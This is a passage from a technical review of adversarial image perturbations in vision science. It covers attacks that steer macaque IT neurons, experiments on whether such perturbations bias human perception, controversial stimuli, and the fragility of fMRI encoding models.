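Whether these are errors depends partly on what the perturbation added to the image. The group noticed that the altered faces had wider mouths and narrower noses, as real monkeys do. To test the effect of these features, they edited them into human faces in Photoshop. At a medium strength, the edited faces produced an error rate of 1% in monkey P, compared with 23% for the attack. This suggests that the attack used more than the features the group had noticed, although a skilled artist might have done better with the same amount of change to the image.

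Yuan and colleagues also tried adversarial training on one of the monkeys, rewarding it for labelling altered faces by their original category. After a month, its error rate on new altered human faces had fallen from 48% to 10%. The test images came from the same model as the training images, so the monkey may have learned to discount that model's characteristic distortions. Recording from the trained monkey, fitting a new model and attacking again would match adversarial training in networks more closely.

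### How small a change can move a neuron

Seven to ten brightness levels is a large perturbation by the standards of machine learning. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, measured IT's sensitivity to much smaller ones. They defined the sensitivity of recording site i as

sᵢ(ε) = average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)| ] / σᵢ

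Here rᵢ(x) is the site's firing rate for photograph x, δ is the perturbation, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to many clean photographs. Dividing by σᵢ puts neurons and network units on the same scale. A sensitivity of 1 means the attack changes the response about as much as the response typically varies from photograph to photograph.

Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a monkey over six days. Each site picked up the combined activity of several neighbouring neurons. They began with a robust ResNet-50 and a random mapping to the 21 sites. Each day they showed the monkey clean photographs and attacked versions, then retrained the entire model on the responses and used it to design the next day's attacks. The attacks improved as the model did, and for the smallest perturbations, the shift in firing grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

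Random variation in firing could have inflated these measurements. Even if a neuron's average response to two images is the same, its measured rates will differ, and the absolute difference is always positive. The group therefore counted a change as positive if it went in the direction predicted by the previous day's model and as negative otherwise, so that pure noise would average to zero. Wrong predictions lower the estimate, so this method tends to underestimate the neurons' sensitivity.

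For comparison, the group measured units in the last layer before the category scores in three networks. In a standard ResNet-50, attacks moved the average unit by more than ten times its normal variation, and the IT sites were about ten times less sensitive. Units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites, even though the attacks on them were true white-box attacks and the group counted the best of 100 attempts for each image. Better attacks on the neurons could only increase the sensitivity measured at the IT sites, which would widen the gap between them and the robust networks.

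Guo and colleagues took photographs from the category that each site responded to least and made small changes to them to raise the site's firing. On average, an ε of 4.0 was enough to match the site's response to its preferred category. At an ε of 10, the sites fired at an average of 310 impulses per second, compared with 216 for their preferred category. The altered photographs usually looked nothing like that category.

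People could not see the smallest perturbations. Fifty online participants judged whether two briefly shown images were identical. At an ε of 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They spotted obviously different pairs 97.4% of the time, so they were paying attention.

Here ε is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An ε defined this way is hard to compare with other perturbation budgets, so the table converts several perturbations to a typical change per pixel value, assuming a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

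| Perturbation | ε | Typical change, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| Guo, smallest | 1 | 0.7 |
| Guo, average needed to match the favourite category | 4 | 2.6 |
| Every value changed by 4/255 | 6.1 | 4 |
| Guo, largest | 10 | 6.6 |
| Yuan, weakest | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Every value changed by 8/255 | 12.2 | 8 |
| Yuan, strongest | 15.2 | 10 |

Guo and colleagues give a range of 21.4 to 43 for Yuan's perturbations, well above the values calculated here from Yuan's mean squared errors. A different image size cannot explain the discrepancy, because it would multiply both ends of a range by the same factor, and the range Guo and colleagues give spans a factor of 2, while the one calculated here spans a factor of about 1.35. On either calculation, Yuan's weakest perturbation is larger than any of Guo's, so comparing their success rates without checking perturbation size would mean comparing very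 different attacks.

### Steering several sites at once

An attack on one site may also disturb its neighbours. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to shift the activity of a group of sites in a chosen direction while leaving the rest of their activity unchanged. They ran six two-day experiments in three monkeys. On the first day, they showed the monkey 10,000 to 11,000 photographs and recorded from typically ten reliable IT sites. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the responses and designed perturbations for new photographs. On the second day, they showed the clean and perturbed versions, typically 40 times each, and recorded the responses.

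The simplest goal was to excite one of seven sites. Across 50 photographs, the perturbations raised the activity of three target sites by an average of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations. The first site fired at 54 to 294 impulses per second for the clean photographs and averaged 514 for the perturbed ones. Each site responded strongly only when it was the target. Since the seven sites can be excited separately, they must respond to at least partly different patterns of pixels.

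Other experiments targeted combinations of sites. The response to each photograph is a point in a space with one dimension per site, and a perturbation shifts it by a vector Δ. For a target direction û of length 1 and n sites, Gaziv and colleagues measured

intended shift = Δ · û

side effect = ‖Δ − (Δ · û)û‖ / √(n − 1)

Across four experiments covering all three animals, the intended shift averaged 2.7 standard deviations. For individual photographs, it was 2.6 times as large as the side effect. When the group averaged the shifts over photographs first, the ratio rose to 4.9, because the side effects differed in direction between photographs and partly cancelled.

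These ratios overstate the precision of the control. Dividing by √(n − 1) averages the side effect across the unintended directions. Ten sites have nine such directions, so an average side effect of about 1 standard deviation means a total unintended shift of about 3. For a single photograph, the population therefore moved about as far off the target axis as along it. In three of the four experiments, the group also chose eight of the ten target directions because the model predicted that they would be the easiest, so the average of 2.7 may not hold for directions chosen at random.

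The model consistently predicted larger shifts and smaller side effects than the neurons showed, though it ranked the directions well from easy to hard. Gaziv and colleagues offer three explanations. Individual monkeys may differ in ways that no single network can capture, the network may be a wrong model of the ventral stream, or the mapping from the network to the recorded sites may be inaccurate. To test the mapping alone, they replaced the monkey with units from the network itself, so that the underlying model was correct by design. Even with as many training images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended shift to side effect was five times lower than predicted. An inaccurate mapping could therefore make the predictions far too optimistic even if the network were a correct model of the ventral stream.

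The researchers found the perturbations nearly imperceptible but did not test this on observers. Their printed objective limits side effects but not pixel changes. The experiment shows how precisely IT can be steered, but it cannot be placed in the table above.

### Equal predictions, unequal control

Guo's and Gaziv's groups used robust networks. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of network mattered. They recorded from face patches in two macaques and fitted two encoding models to the responses to 800 photographs. One model was based on a standard ResNet-50 and the other on a robust version. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

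For the five most reliable sites in each monkey, the group used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from an image that should suppress the site to one that should excite it. They showed these images to the monkey the next day and correlated the predicted and measured firing.

| | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

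The robust model tended to strengthen the contours of faces, while the standard one added texture resembling hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made controversial stimuli, images that one model predicted would excite a site and the other predicted would suppress it. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the responses.

The earlier work used only two ResNets and ten sites, but the group has since extended it. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes recordings from V3, V4 and IT in five macaques, with encoding models built on ten networks. Most of the networks other than AlexNet, the oldest, predicted responses to natural photographs similarly well. The robust networks, both a ResNet and a vision transformer, controlled the neurons best. According to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate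 Visual Cortex* (2026), the 11 target firing rates extended far beyond a neuron's normal range.

If a model can be used to control a neuron's response well, it has captured some of the features that drive that neuron, for images close to the photographs tested. The model may still not match the visual system in general. Reznik and colleagues point out that perturbations can transfer from robust networks to cortex, or to human judgements, even when the two systems correspond only partly.

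### Why a good predictor can fail at control

To predict a neuron's responses to photographs, a model needs accurate weights for the features that vary between photographs, but to control the neuron, it needs accurate weights for every feature that the attacker can change. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for linear regression in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*.

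Photographs differ a lot in their coarse structure and very little in their finest detail. Take a coarse feature with a variance of 100 and a fine one with a variance of 0.01, and suppose they are uncorrelated. In ordinary regression, the typical error in a fitted weight is

√[ noise variance / (number of images × feature variance) ]

With 1,000 images and a noise variance of 100, the error is about 0.03 for the coarse feature and about 3 for the fine one. The fine feature varies so little that the data hardly constrain its weight.

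Suppose the neuron responds to the coarse feature with a weight of 1 and ignores the fine one. Model A has the correct weights, 1 and 0. Model B has weights of 1 and 3, a typical error for these data. On photographs, B's mistake adds only 3² × 0.01 = 0.09 to its error variance, while the neuron's responses have a variance of 100, so no realistic recording of responses to photographs could distinguish the two models.

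An attacker who wants to raise the predicted response by 10 with the smallest possible change will alter each feature in proportion to its weight. With model A, the attacker raises the coarse feature by 10, and the neuron's response rises by 10. With model B, the attacker raises the coarse feature by 1 and the fine feature by 3. Model B predicts an increase of 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, but the neuron's response rises by only 1 because the neuron responds only to the coarse feature.

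If model B receives the image that the attacker made with model A, it correctly predicts an increase of 10. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues also found in the monkey experiments that some models whose own images failed to control neurons could still predict which images from other models would work. The models that failed at control also tended to add fine detail to their images, as the theory predicts.

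Ridge regression, which the group used in the experiments, penalises large weights and should reduce the problem. But a penalty chosen for accuracy on photographs is unlikely to remove an error that barely affects predictions for photographs. Adversarial training probably helps because it makes a network's features less responsive to faint, fine-grained patterns, so fewer of these patterns can distort the regression's predictions. The theory covers only a linear model, so this explanation of the robust networks' advantage still needs a direct test.

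The example also shows why an optimised image tends to have a smaller effect than the model predicts. The attacker searches for the change with the largest predicted effect, which favours features whose weights are too high. This may explain some of the overshoot in Gaziv's experiments. A weak effect from a standard network's attack is also poor evidence that cortex is robust, because most of the permitted change to the image may have gone into patterns that only the model responds to.

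### Sensitive neurons and stable perception

Guo's attacks altered firing in monkey IT with image changes that people cannot see, so those changes must have passed through the earlier stages of the visual system. At least in the monkey, then, cortex is not robust in the strong sense of filtering out every small perturbation before it reaches IT.

This does not rule out the correction mechanism that Han and colleagues proposed, because their perturbations targeted a network. Yuan's control images, also made by attacking a network, barely shifted the neurons' responses towards the wrong category. Earlier visual areas may have removed those perturbations, or the images may have changed IT activity along directions that the classifiers did not use.

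Guo and colleagues call their result an apparent paradox because perception seems far more stable than the neurons it depends on. They suggest that primate behaviour may be less robust than people assume, or that either the population of neurons or a later area corrects the errors of individual cells.

Pooling is one way a population could do this. Suppose a monkey tells dogs from birds by the average activity of 1,000 neurons, each of which fires 1 standard deviation more for dogs than for birds. An attack on a bird photograph changes one neuron's response by 3 standard deviations and happens to change each of the others by 1, up or down at random. The average then typically changes by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is 3% of the difference between a bird and a dog. The animal therefore still sees a bird, even though the target neuron responds as if to an extreme stimulus.

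An attacker could target the average instead. How well that works depends on whether the neurons are sensitive to the same pixel patterns. Suppose each neuron responds roughly linearly to small perturbations, and its own best perturbation moves it by 1 standard deviation. If the best perturbations for any two of the N neurons have a correlation of c, the largest possible shift in the average is

√[ c + (1 − c)/N ]

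| Correlation c | Largest shift in the average of 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Pooling protects the animal well if the neurons' weaknesses are unrelated, and not at all if they are identical. Even a correlation of 0.01 between their weaknesses triples the attacker's effect, and adding more neurons would then hardly help.

Pooling across many units does not by itself make a network robust. A standard ResNet-50 computes each category score from 2,048 units, yet a small perturbation can change its label. Pooling could explain the difference between brains and networks only if the weaknesses of IT neurons were less aligned than those of network units, relative to the signals that separate categories. Gaziv's selective control of single sites shows that the weaknesses of IT neurons are not identical, but nobody has reported how correlated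 they are across a large population.

The face experiments are consistent with pooling. Yuan and colleagues targeted the pattern of activity across 22 neurons and changed some of the choices made by monkeys and people, but their perturbations were many times larger than the smallest ones that changed responses at Guo's sites. This difference in size can't be attributed to pooling because the studies also differed in other ways, including the networks, the tasks and the kind of neuron.

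Random variability might also contribute. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that adding neuron-like noise to a network's responses made it less vulnerable to attack. In the noisy networks, the responses to clean and perturbed inputs overlapped. Feedback could also have corrected the response later, since Guo and Gaziv both counted impulses only between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

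Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT may produce the same percept. That would fit the hypothesis that perturbations change IT activity but not decisions. However, neither their experiment nor Guo's tested what the monkeys perceived, and Yuan's group measured neurons and behaviour in different animals. The recordings also sample very little of IT, which Gaziv and colleagues estimate has about 10 million neurons. An attack can look selective across ten recorded sites while changing thousands of unrecorded ones. None of these experiments recorded from people, so it is unknown whether human IT is equally sensitive.

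To test pooling directly, an experimenter would record hundreds of IT neurons while a monkey reports the category of each image. The experimenter would attack single neurons, small groups, and the weighted sum of responses that best predicts the monkey's choices, using the same fitted model and the same limit on perturbation size. If pooling protects perception, attacks on the weighted sum should shift it by a much smaller fraction of its normal range than attacks on single neurons shift those neurons. If the fractions are similar and the monkey still answers correctly, the protection must come from processing after IT or from later activity within IT.

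## Whether adversarial images change what people see

To study how the brain resists adversarial images, researchers first need to know how well people resist them. If a photograph of a dog is altered so that networks label it "cat", the alteration might have no effect on people, make them slightly more likely to answer "cat" when they have to choose, or make the photograph look like a cat to them. Each case would involve different brain activity, and only behavioural experiments can show which one occurs.

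### Brief looks at altered photographs

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds. Ten high-contrast masks followed, each lasting 20 milliseconds. Participants pressed a button to choose between two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The brief exposure made small effects easier to detect, because people with unlimited time make very few errors on such photographs. It also left less time for feedback within the visual system, which makes human vision more like a feedforward network.

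The group attacked ten networks at once, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They gave each network an extra first layer that blurs the image away from the centre of gaze, as the eye does. The perturbations pushed each photograph towards the other category in its pair and changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness levels, eight times the usual cap for ImageNet. The adversarial images succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time against two networks that the group had not attacked. When the group flipped the perturbations top to bottom before adding them, those two networks' labels changed for fewer than 1.5% of images.

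People made more errors on the adversarial images than on the flipped controls. Veerabadran and colleagues later reported that the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points.

Extra errors do not prove that a dog looked more like a cat, because the perturbation may have hidden the features that distinguish the two. Veerabadran and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they repeated the cat and dog test online with no time limit. People got 13.5% of the adversarial images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

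Elsayed and colleagues also showed people a photograph from neither category, such as an aeroplane, altered by up to 40 levels towards "dog", and asked whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the target category more than half the time for all three pairs. Hidden features cannot easily explain this result, because hiding parts of an aeroplane would not favour "dog" over "cat". The perturbations must therefore have carried some information about the target.

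### Subtle changes without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the perturbations to at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side until they chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. The three experiments used different pairs, and each had about 390 online participants.

In the first experiment, one copy of a cat photograph was altered to look more cat-like to the networks and the other to look less so. People might have preferred the first copy only because it was sharper. The second experiment compared an adversarial copy with one that carried the same perturbation flipped left to right, but the adversarial copy looked more distorted. In the third and most convincing experiment, both copies showed something unrelated, such as an omelette, with one altered towards "cat"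 and the other towards a different category, such as "truck". People had to choose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. Their choices changed with the question although the images stayed the same, so a general preference for the sharper or more distorted copy cannot explain the result.

Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, people followed the perturbation about 4 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and about 6 points more often in the other two. In the third experiment, people followed a perturbation of 2 brightness levels on 52% of trials, while a network that the researchers had not attacked directly followed it on 85.3%. Comparing people with this network is fairer than comparing them with a directly attacked one, because both faced a transfer attack.

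The unattacked network was also poor at predicting which images would sway people most. The correlation between its bias and people's across images ranged from 0.13 to 0.29, so the two shared a general tendency but mostly differed on individual images.

The choice of network to attack made some difference. In another experiment, with 396 people, Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks with those from self-attention networks, which let distant parts of an image influence each other directly. With perturbations of 16 levels, people chose the self-attention copy as more like the target on roughly 61% of trials. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the difference in edges.

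### A bias is not a mistaken percept

A person who picks one omelette image as more cat-like than another does not think it is a cat. People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single images altered by up to 16 levels.

A simple model shows how the same small effect can look large in one test and vanish in another. Suppose each look at a photograph gives a person some evidence for "dog" over "cat", plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The person answers "dog" if the sum is above zero. For a photograph of a dog, the evidence averages 3 after a long look and 1 after a brief, masked one. An adversarial perturbation lowers both averages by 0.25.

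| Test | Without the perturbation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming after a long look | 0.13% errors | 0.30% errors |
| Naming after a brief look | 16% errors | 23% errors |
| Choosing the more cat-like of two copies | 50% choose either copy | 57% choose the altered copy |

The brief test is sensitive because the evidence is close to zero. The paired test is sensitive because both copies show the same dog, so the dog's own effect cancels out. In ordinary viewing, the same perturbation would cause fewer than two extra errors per thousand looks, so the near-perfect animacy judgements in Han's scanner do not rule out a bias of this size.

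The bias in people's choices rules out the strictest accounts of human resistance, in which the eye blurs these perturbations away or later visual areas remove them completely. Some of their effect must reach the stage where people compare categories, even when the perturbations change pixels by only 2 brightness levels. The output of a classifier trained on brain responses should then shift slightly towards the attacker's category, though perhaps by too little for fMRI to detect.

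### Guessing the label of a fooling image

Fooling images have no original object for a person to keep seeing, so they raise a different question. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled some strange pictures and asked them to guess its labels. The images stayed on the screen until people answered. Each of the eight experiments had about 200 online participants, except one that had 400.

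The first experiment used 48 fooling images made by an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varied images and kept those that AlexNet labelled most confidently. People chose between AlexNet's label for an image and a random label from another image in the set. They chose AlexNet's label on 74% of trials, and 98% of participants did better than chance. When people could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of participants beat chance. When people were asked "What is this?" instead of being asked to imitate a machine, 90% beat chance, so the result did not depend on the instruction to imitate a machine.

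Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to how Zhou and Firestone counted agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with AlexNet, plus half of the people with exactly one. About 45% of people guessing at random would therefore count as agreeing. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched AlexNet on half or more of the images.

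Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the average agreement for all the experiments. The last column here corrects their figures for guessing, on the simple assumption that people either identify the network's label or pick at random.

| Images and available choices | Agreement | Chance | Beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
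| Fooling images, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Images like television static, eight to choose from | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
| Photographs with a small noisy patch, two labels | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

Zhou and Firestone were right that people do better than chance at guessing the network's label for an image. With 48 labels to choose from, they picked the network's label about five times as often as chance would predict. But most of this agreement came from a subset of the images. One of the easiest, labelled "chainlink fence", more or less showed a chainlink fence. For 21 of the 48 fooling images, agreement was at or below chance.

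The critics ran experiments to test why people agree with the network. In the first, 200 people saw ten of the fooling images with four labels each. For half of them, the three wrong labels were random. For the other half, the researchers chose wrong labels that shared a visible feature with the image. For example, an image with a bright orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano", came with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement was 49.8% with random labels and 28.5% with the chosen ones, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Corrected for guessing, people identified the network's label on about 33% of trials with random labels and 5% with chosen ones. They could apparently narrow an image down to a family of objects, but rarely to the one the network chose.

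Agreement also depended on the image. A separate group rated five fooling images for each of ten categories, and another 200 people saw either the best-rated or the worst-rated image from each category. These 200 people agreed with the network more often than chance on the best images and less often than chance on the worst, even though networks were equally confident about both. When Dujmović and colleagues used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled identically, people did no better. When the wrong labels shared features with the image, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance.

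Their fourth experiment used the images most similar to the fooling images in Zhang's fMRI study. They used gradients to turn random pixels into images that AlexNet or ResNet-18 labelled with over 99% confidence. They then showed three such images to 200 people, who tried to pick the one that contained a named object. People performed at chance overall and did not do significantly better than chance on any single image. Zhang's images started from an average photograph and were made with a penalty on extreme pixel values, so they may be a little easier to interpret. Still, Zhang's participants probably saw nothing that suggested AlexNet's label.

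The two sides disagree less about what people see than about how to interpret it. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants recognised most of the objects. They note that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog, and that a network cannot express this distinction because it must always pick a label. Dujmović and colleagues argue that the network differs from human vision in being nearly certain of one label out of a thousand. Both descriptions fit the data. The forced choice explains why a network gives a label at all, but not why it rates "volcano" so much higher than "table lamp".

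Zhou and Firestone also doubt that anyone could see the gibbon in the famous panda photograph. They suggest that people might miss it because of the limits of the eye, rather than because people and networks recognise objects differently. Dujmović and colleagues reply that limited eyesight cannot be the main explanation for adversarial images in general, because many attacks make changes that people see clearly and ignore.

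### Photographs altered with robust networks

The perturbations described so far came from networks that either had no adversarial training or weren't chosen for it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether perturbations generated with robust networks affect people more. They recruited 119 people online and showed each image for 200 milliseconds with no mask. Participants then chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

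The group altered the same photographs using a standard ResNet-50 and three robust versions of it. The main results are for perturbations with an ε of 30, three times the largest in Guo's monkey experiment, measured in the same units. An ε of 30 typically changes each pixel value by about 20 brightness levels. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by an ε of about 130, and the group estimated that random changes with an ε of up to 30 do not affect how people classify objects.

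At this size, perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations from the best robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category by the same amount had no such effect.

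The disruption was about the same at exposures between 100 and 800 milliseconds. If human resistance depended mainly on slow feedback that corrects an initial error, the disruption should have fallen as viewing time increased. However, there may be no error for feedback to correct, because the perturbed image may now contain good evidence for the new category.

That possibility makes it hard to call the answers mistakes. If most people see a frog in an altered photograph of a dog, even after looking for most of a second, the image may have become a picture of a frog. Elsayed and colleagues anticipated this problem. To show that an attack fools people who have unlimited time, an experimenter needs a standard for the correct answer other than what people see. The experiment is better evidence about which small changes affect human vision than about human error.

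As a fair baseline, Gaziv and colleagues also tested the images on a second network with the same design but a different random start. With standard networks, the second network was highly sensitive to the images, while people were hardly affected. The gap was much smaller with the best robust networks, but disrupting people as much as the second network still took a perturbation about twice as large.

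People's resistance to attacks made using standard networks therefore doesn't show that they resist all image changes of that size. Similarly, in Yuan's experiments on monkey face neurons, the attack worked when the attacker used a better model of the brain.

### Images on which models disagree

Gaziv and colleagues looked for changes to an image that alter one network's label, then checked whether people's labels changed in the same way. That is not enough to show that robust networks classify images as people do. A harder test is to find images that two networks label differently, because a person choosing between the two labels can agree with only one network.

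Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced this method. To find an image that model A labels 7 and model B labels 3, they start from random noise and follow the gradient of a score:

score = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Here p_A(7) is the probability model A assigns to a 7 being present. Suppose A assigns 0.9 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, while B assigns 0.8 to 3 and 0.1 to 7. The four terms are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is 0.8, the smallest of them, and the image passes the group's threshold of 0.75. If B also assigned 0.9 to 7, the last term would be 0.1 and the image would fail.

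Kriegeskorte explains in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026) that ordinary images are poor tests of which model works as people do. People and models all read normal digits almost perfectly, for example. The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review of the approach by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte, *Making models disagree to learn how brains compute*. The review connects the approach to Bayesian optimal experimental design, which selects the experiment that should most reduce uncertainty about which theory is right.

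In the first experiment by Golan and colleagues, 30 people saw 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits. Of the nine models tested, a generative one best predicted these ratings. It learns what images of each digit look like and classifies a new image as the digit that best accounts for it. In the second experiment, 60 people rated small images from CIFAR-10, and the best of seven models was a hybrid trained both to classify images and to estimate how probable they are. Two adversarially trained networks ranked next, and on the controversial images alone they did not differ significantly from the hybrid. No model in either experiment reached the noise ceiling.

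When both models in a pair were ordinary classifiers, people usually saw no object in the resulting images. Such images show that the models differ from people, but not whether models and people place the boundary between two real categories differently. Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates images resembling photographs. All 1,008 of their images contained object-like shapes.

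Each image was designed to make two of the four robust networks disagree on its label, such as "lion" and "race car". Ten people judged each image with no time limit, choosing between the two labels and rating their confidence. On the images designed to test them, the networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the networks matched their choice 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

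The design partly determines these figures. The two networks always disagree, so every human choice matches exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks has to be 50%. Individual networks could still have scored far from 50%. If one had classified images as people do, it would have scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. The result therefore shows that none of the four shares people's category boundaries and none is clearly closer to them than the rest.

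The other tests do not have this constraint. On images designed to make two other networks disagree, the same four networks matched people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. The 17 further robust networks matched one another on these images about as often (67.2% of the time on average) as they matched people (67.3%). Among the 17, those that were more accurate under attack did not agree with people more often.

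### How both results can hold

Images made with a robust network can be effective at changing what people see even if the network's category boundaries differ from people's. This can happen if the network uses some of the features that people use, along with others that they ignore. Suppose a person decides between "dog" and "frog" using only a feature x. Robust network A uses x + a, and robust network B uses x + b, where a and b are features that people ignore. A standard network relies far more on such a feature, using x + 10a.

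An attacker with a limit on the total squared change alters each feature in proportion to its weight. With an ε of 10 in these units, an attack on network A raises x and a by 7.1 each, so the person's percept shifts a lot. An attack of the same size on the standard network raises a by almost 10 but x by only 1.0, so the person barely notices. Gaziv and colleagues found this pattern.

To make A and B disagree, the attacker instead increases the difference between them, (x + a) − (x + b) = a − b, in which the shared feature x cancels out. The attacker therefore raises a, lowers b and leaves x alone. The person's answer still depends on x, so it matches each network's answer about half the time. A third network that uses x + c still shares x with the person. If x and c are independent and follow the same bell-shaped distribution around zero, this network and the person agree on 75% of the images.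 The example reproduces both the chance-level agreement of the targeted networks and the better agreement of the others.

Real networks differ from people in more complicated ways, and the two experiments also searched different sets of images. Gaziv and colleagues stayed fairly close to a starting image, whereas Reznik and colleagues could use any image BigGAN could generate. Adversarial training constrains a network's labels only near its training photographs. Far from those photographs, the networks share no constraint that would make their category boundaries match people's.

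The type of training may also matter. Gaziv's most effective network was trained on perturbations with a limit on the total squared change. The group found that networks trained with a limit on the change to each pixel shifted people's choices significantly less. Reznik's networks were all trained with this per-pixel limit, and Reznik and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to other types of robustness. Running their test on Gaziv's network would show how much of the mismatch comes from the choice of limit.

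## How fragile brain-fitted networks are, and whether robust ones fit better

In macaques, robust networks gave better control of IT neurons than standard networks that predicted responses to photographs equally well. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) tested whether models of the human brain also differ in ways that prediction accuracy doesn't show. They fitted encoding models to existing fMRI data, then attacked the models to measure how far an invisible change to a photograph could shift a voxel's predicted response.

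### Attacking a predicted response

The brain data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of 7-tesla scans of eight people looking at photographs. McNeal and Ratan Murty used three areas of higher visual cortex: the fusiform face area, the extrastriate body area, and the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes. They fitted the models using responses to 485 photographs and tested them on another 515.

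Each model fed photographs through a fixed network and used ridge regression to predict voxel responses from the network's most predictive layer. Fourteen of the networks were standard: eight convolutional networks, three vision transformers, and three trained on images and text together, such as CLIP, which matches pictures to captions. The researchers added versions of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training.

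They defined the sensitivity of voxel i as

sᵢ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | g(f(x))ᵢ − g(f(x + δ))ᵢ |

Here f is the network up to the chosen layer, g is the fitted mapping to voxels, x is the photograph and δ is the perturbation. The measure resembles the one Guo's group used on monkey neurons, except that both responses are predictions. For each photograph, the researchers ran one attack to raise the prediction and another to lower it, and kept the larger change. They ran nearly two million attacks in all.

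The main attacks used an ε of 5, in the same units as the monkey experiments, which is a typical change of about 3.3 brightness levels per pixel value. A second set of attacks capped the change at 3 levels per value, and its results correlated at 0.97 with those of the main attacks.

All the standard models were fragile, even at an ε of 1. In one example, a photograph of a face evoked a high predicted response in the face area, as it should. A barely visible perturbation pushed the CLIP-based model's prediction well outside its normal range. Shuffled noise of the same strength had little or no effect, so the size of the change alone can't explain the shift. Perturbations changed the robust models' predictions much less.

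The standard models differed far more in sensitivity than in accuracy. In an earlier report on the project, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, McNeal, Deb and Murty (2025) divided each score by the highest one and computed the variance across models, which was .002 for accuracy and .025 for sensitivity. A typical model therefore differed from the average by about 4% of the top score in accuracy and about 16% in sensitivity.

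McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude that sensitivity is a sharper test of brain models than accuracy. But a measure, such as the number of weights in a network, can separate models well without showing which one is most like the brain. To show that with sensitivity, researchers need to know how sensitive the brain is, and McNeal (2025), in slides for a talk on the same work, marks the brain's true sensitivity as unknown.

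The paper assumes that brain responses should hardly change when people can't see the perturbation. Guo's monkey recordings give reason to doubt this, because IT sites reacted strongly to attacks with ε below 5. An accurate model of those sites would also react strongly to such attacks. But the sites were still far less sensitive than units in a standard network, so standard models probably are too fragile, even if the ideal model is not the most stable one. Human voxels may also be more stable than monkey recording sites, because each voxel pools far more neurons.

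Some of the fragility comes from the fitted mapping rather than the network. McNeal, Deb and Murty found that sparse mappings, which predict each voxel from a few network units, improved robustness by up to 51% without reducing accuracy. This is consistent with the regression theory of Wang, Prince and colleagues, since 485 photographs are few for fitting thousands of weights per voxel. The full dataset contains 73,000 photographs, or roughly 9,000 per participant, so refitting the models with more of them would show how much fragility remains.

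### What transfer between models shows

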